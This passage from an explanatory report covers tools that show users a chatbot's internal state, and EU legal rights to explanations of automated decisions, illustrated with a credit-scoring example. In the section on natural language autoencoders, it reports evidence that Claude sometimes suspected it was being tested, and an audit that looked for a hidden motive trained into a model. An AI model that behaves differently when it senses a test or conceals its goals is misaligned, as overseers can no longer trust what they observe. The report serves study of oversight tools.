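Participants wanted to see the display (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and use the controls (6.0), and they were more willing to use TalkTuner than the ordinary chat window. But five were uncomfortable with the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. Ten said their trust depended on whether the display described them correctly. A correct description is a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers, since a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly can still give them wrong information about flights. Chen and colleagues did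 not measure whether users became better at predicting the chatbot or got better advice.

### System models and user models

TalkTuner grew out of a 2023 proposal by Viégas and Wattenberg, who also worked on TalkTuner. They suggested that chatbots should have dashboards showing the "user model", the chatbot's internal representation of the person it is talking to, and the "system model", its representation of itself. TalkTuner shows a user model, while Karny and colleagues describe their own display as a system model.

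Users can check a chatbot's user model against what they know about themselves. A 20-year-old who is shown "older adult" sees the error at once and can correct it. Users can check the system model only against the chatbot's replies, which may not be enough to tell whether it is right, as P224's case shows. A false reading of the system model is therefore more likely to go unnoticed, and it could also do more harm. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could make the display show less sycophancy so that its chatbot's answers seem more factual.

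On the other hand, what users learn from a system model may be useful beyond the current conversation. A user who learned that a chatbot becomes more sycophantic when people describe their political opinions could use that knowledge in later conversations, provided that the reading was right and the chatbot had not changed. Learning that the chatbot has mistaken them for someone else helps mainly with the current one.

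### Models that teach users about themselves

Both displays reduce a model's state to a few numbers that researchers chose in advance, but a user might want to ask about something no designer thought of. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should explain themselves to people in conversation. The model would work out what the user knows and use that to help them build a better mental model of the system. For instance, a programmer who wonders why a model keeps rearranging their code might get a few examples, predict what the model would do with another file, and then see where the prediction went wrong.

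The paper, whose authors are mostly at Google DeepMind, contrasts this with methods that inspect a model's internals. The larger hope is that people could learn concepts that models have and humans lack, so that human understanding doesn't fall further behind.

Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation gives a less complete account than inspection might. The method also depends on a cooperative model, so they consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive. Even an honest model may not know why it behaves as it does. For this reason, Chen and colleagues rejected simply asking the chatbot, citing evidence that language models give convincing but false accounts of their own reasoning. TalkTuner also shows how the teaching could go wrong, since a model that gives shorter answers to people it takes to be less educated may also give them poorer lessons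 about itself.

Such teaching would be hard to evaluate. Researchers can show the same heatmap to a hundred people, but in a conversation each person's questions change what the model says next. Two users may learn different things from the same model, and the results alone can't show how much of the difference is due to the model's teaching and how much to the user. A simulation test after the conversation would at least show whether users had learned to predict the model, and not just whether they had enjoyed the conversation.

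### Translating activations into words

A newer method inspects a model's internal state and describes it in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The systems in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

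This training rewards descriptions that carry information, but it doesn't directly reward true sentences, and some descriptions contain made-up details. One description of a short poem about a rabbit and a carrot quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which aren't in the poem. The made-up details usually fit the theme, as when a description of a passage about a dynasty names a king the passage doesn't mention. A reader can catch these errors by checking the passage. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's own account of the method, warns that statements about the model's reasoning may have the same fault, and there is no text to check those against.

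The researchers therefore look for indirect evidence. To check descriptions suggesting that Claude suspected it was being tested, they compared how often these appeared with different kinds of text. Such descriptions appeared on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming test and in less than 1% of the real conversations they examined. They became less common when the researchers rewrote test material to be more realistic. The researchers also edited a description so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edit back into activations and added these to the model's own. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

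Success was less common on a harder task. Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden motive, and automated investigators tried to discover it without access to the training data. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. A user who saw only one description next to a chatbot's reply could not do either.

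Demand for reading models' internal states is growing because their written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted its efforts from explaining neural networks completely to building tools that can help with safety soon, including ones that read activations directly. Lindsey says that improving, evaluating and deploying such tools becomes more urgent as models write out less of their reasoning.

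## What European law entitles users to know

Companies can choose whether to show users a chatbot's internal state, but they have less choice about what to disclose when an AI system helps decide who gets a loan or a job. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes such systems as high-risk and sets duties for the company that develops one (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer. The law entitles the loan officer who oversees the system and the applicant affected by it to different information.

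### What the loan officer must be able to understand

Article 13 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply instructions that cover a system's "capabilities and limitations of performance". The instructions must state the accuracy that deployers can expect and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. "When appropriate", they must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. This information can help deployers form a mental model of the system, including its error boundary as far as the provider knows it.

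The Act's requirements for individual outputs are weaker. Deployers must be able to interpret outputs, but the instructions only have to describe a system's ability to explain them "where applicable".

Article 14 covers the people who oversee a system. The provider has to deliver it in such a way that they can:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and notice when something goes wrong
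- remain aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for the tendency to overreliance
- "correctly interpret" outputs, with the help of any available tools
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" an output
- stop the system safely.

These are duties to make understanding possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no test of whether the officer has understood anything. Its provision on overreliance concerns awareness, whereas the experiments measured how often people followed wrong advice.

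The rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, depends less on understanding the system. Deployers may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

### What the applicant can ask for

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank, for example, would have to explain whether the system's score alone determined the decision or an officer weighed it against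 other evidence.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Mondaq, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*), so a lender can't necessarily avoid the GDPR requirement by having an employee sign the refusal. A commentary published by AlgoSoc therefore argues that Article 86 may have a limited practical effect.

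### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what "meaningful information" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had used an automated assessment that rated her credit standing too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it didn't have to say more because of trade secrets, and lost in 2019. But the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told the customer enough.

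It had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that rated her credit as very good, so the explanation didn't fit the refusal.

When the customer challenged the city's decision, a Vienna court asked an expert what information she would need. The expert listed the data used for each factor, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year so that she could check all this.

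The Court of Justice instead requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because people can't readily understand either. The apartment-price experiments support this for long formulas, but not for short ones. The Court reasoned that the purpose of the right is to help people use their GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and give their point of view, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

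The Court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. It left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in the customer's case.

The words "actually applied" make soundness a legal requirement. If equal weighting did not produce the score that led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain what did. But the customer can't easily check the answer. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

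The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial services twelve days after the judgment. It warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that answers must address the individual case. Companies that fail to comply risk a fine.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's scoring system starts everyone at 520 points. It adds 10 points for each year at the current address and 1 point for every €50 of monthly income, and subtracts 30 for each missed payment. The bank refuses anyone with fewer than 580 points. An applicant who has lived at her address for one year, earns €2,500 a month and has missed one payment gets 520 + 10 + 50 − 30 = 550 points.

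| What could have been different | New score |
|---|---|
| No missed payment | 580 |
| Four years at the address instead of one | 580 |
| Monthly income of €4,000 | 580 |

Each row correctly identifies a change that would have altered the result, but some are more useful to the applicant than others. If the bank tells her about the missed payment and it was somebody else's, she can have the record corrected and ask the bank to decide again. If the bank mentions only her address, she has nothing to dispute. The Court did not specify which variations a company must disclose, so a lender could choose the least awkward one.

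Some variations are useful only for a complaint. The Vienna court's expert gave date of birth and sex as examples of the data behind a factor. A female applicant who learns that the bank would have accepted a man with the same record can't use this to get accepted, but it would be strong evidence of discrimination.

The officer also needs to know for which applicants the score is misleading. Suppose that 15% of all applicants with about 550 points fail to repay, but only 5% of those who recently moved to the country do. Newcomers lose points for a short time at their address, which in their case has little to do with whether they pay their debts. If the bank accepts risks of up to 10%, it is turning away newcomers it should accept. An officer who knows this can look at a newcomer's bank statements instead of relying on the score. The officer couldn't learn this from the explanation of one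 refusal, because a single year at an address would look like an ordinary reason for losing points.

If the applicant is a newcomer, what the officer knows would also be her best argument. But Article 13 gives the bank the figures for particular groups, and Article 86 doesn't clearly entitle her to them. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues for a broader reading, under which an explanation must enable people to recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, because otherwise they can't make an effective complaint. BEUC wants official guidelines to establish this, and to encourage companies to explain decisions without being asked.

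### Which duties apply in December 2026

On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Who benefits | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and their overseers | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
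| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected persons | 2 August 2026, with the limits described below |
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Staff | 2 February 2025, weakened on 27 July 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to automated decisions | 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Loan applicants | 20 November 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86. It also exempts systems already in use when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Someone whom a bank turns down today because of an existing scoring system may therefore have a right under Article 86 that she can't yet use.

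The Court of Justice has already received two cases that invoke the article, one between the Bulgarian phone company Yettel and a customer. Smith (2026) wrote in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither case could succeed under the article yet and that both had problems besides timing.

Loan applicants can use the GDPR and the new Consumer Credit Directive. According to Guillem Izquierdo's *Los derechos del consumidor*, the directive gives them a clear explanation, a chance to give their point of view, and a review of the assessment. These safeguards apply whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves automated processing", according to the European Parliament's summary, so the decision needn't be fully automated. In Germany, the new rules also cover small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20.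 November 2026*.

The GDPR right could still change, because the European Commission has proposed separate amendments to that law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that a draft from the member states' governments seemed to drop the proposed changes to the article on automated decisions.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not "guarantee any specific level" of it in any individual. The stated reason is the burden on companies, particularly small ones. A bank could probably comply by offering a course, even if its officers learned nothing from it. Even the stricter duty might have achieved little through general lessons, since such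 lessons did not stop pupils from relying on ChatGPT's wrong answers. An officer could also understand AI in general without knowing that this particular score is unreliable for newcomers.

### Can today's explanation methods meet these duties?

The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for developers, matches explainability techniques to several parts of Article 13 and describes them as a direct source of information for explaining outputs. But the officer and the applicant also have to be able to use that information, and ensuring that they can is harder than supplying it.

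SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, summarises more sceptical recent research. A Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany found that the most popular methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

The second criticism holds for methods such as SHAP, which calculate an explanation from the model and the applicant's data, without any information about whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Two people with identical data get identical explanations, even if one would have repaid and the other would not.

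This matters less if the mistake is in the data. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against her can show that it wasn't hers, as the Court intended. If the data are right but the model is inaccurate for newcomers, her own explanation won't reveal the fault. She would need results for many applicants, which only the bank, the provider or a regulator is likely to have.

SHAP also doesn't provide the information that the Court suggested, because its credits don't show what would happen if a fact changed. Lenders can get that information by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. Current methods can easily do this for a scoring system with a few dozen inputs. But people may not understand the result, since many participants in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues misread explanations of this kind.

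For the officer, measurements are more promising than explanations. A provider can test how often a score is wrong for newcomers, young people or the self-employed, and put the results in the instructions. This works only for the groups the provider tests. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports the objection that overseers don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. The trial with biased diagnostic models supports this objection, since highlights on the X-rays did not reliably protect clinicians from bad advice.

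Language models make the Court's standard harder to meet. A bank that used a chatbot to assess loan applications could easily get fluent reasons for each refusal, but it would struggle to prove that these were the principles "actually applied". It could test a reason, such as a missed payment, by resubmitting the application without the missed payment and seeing whether the answer changed. If the chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same application, the bank would have to repeat the test many times, and could then tell the applicant only how much the missed payment had lowered her chances of approval.
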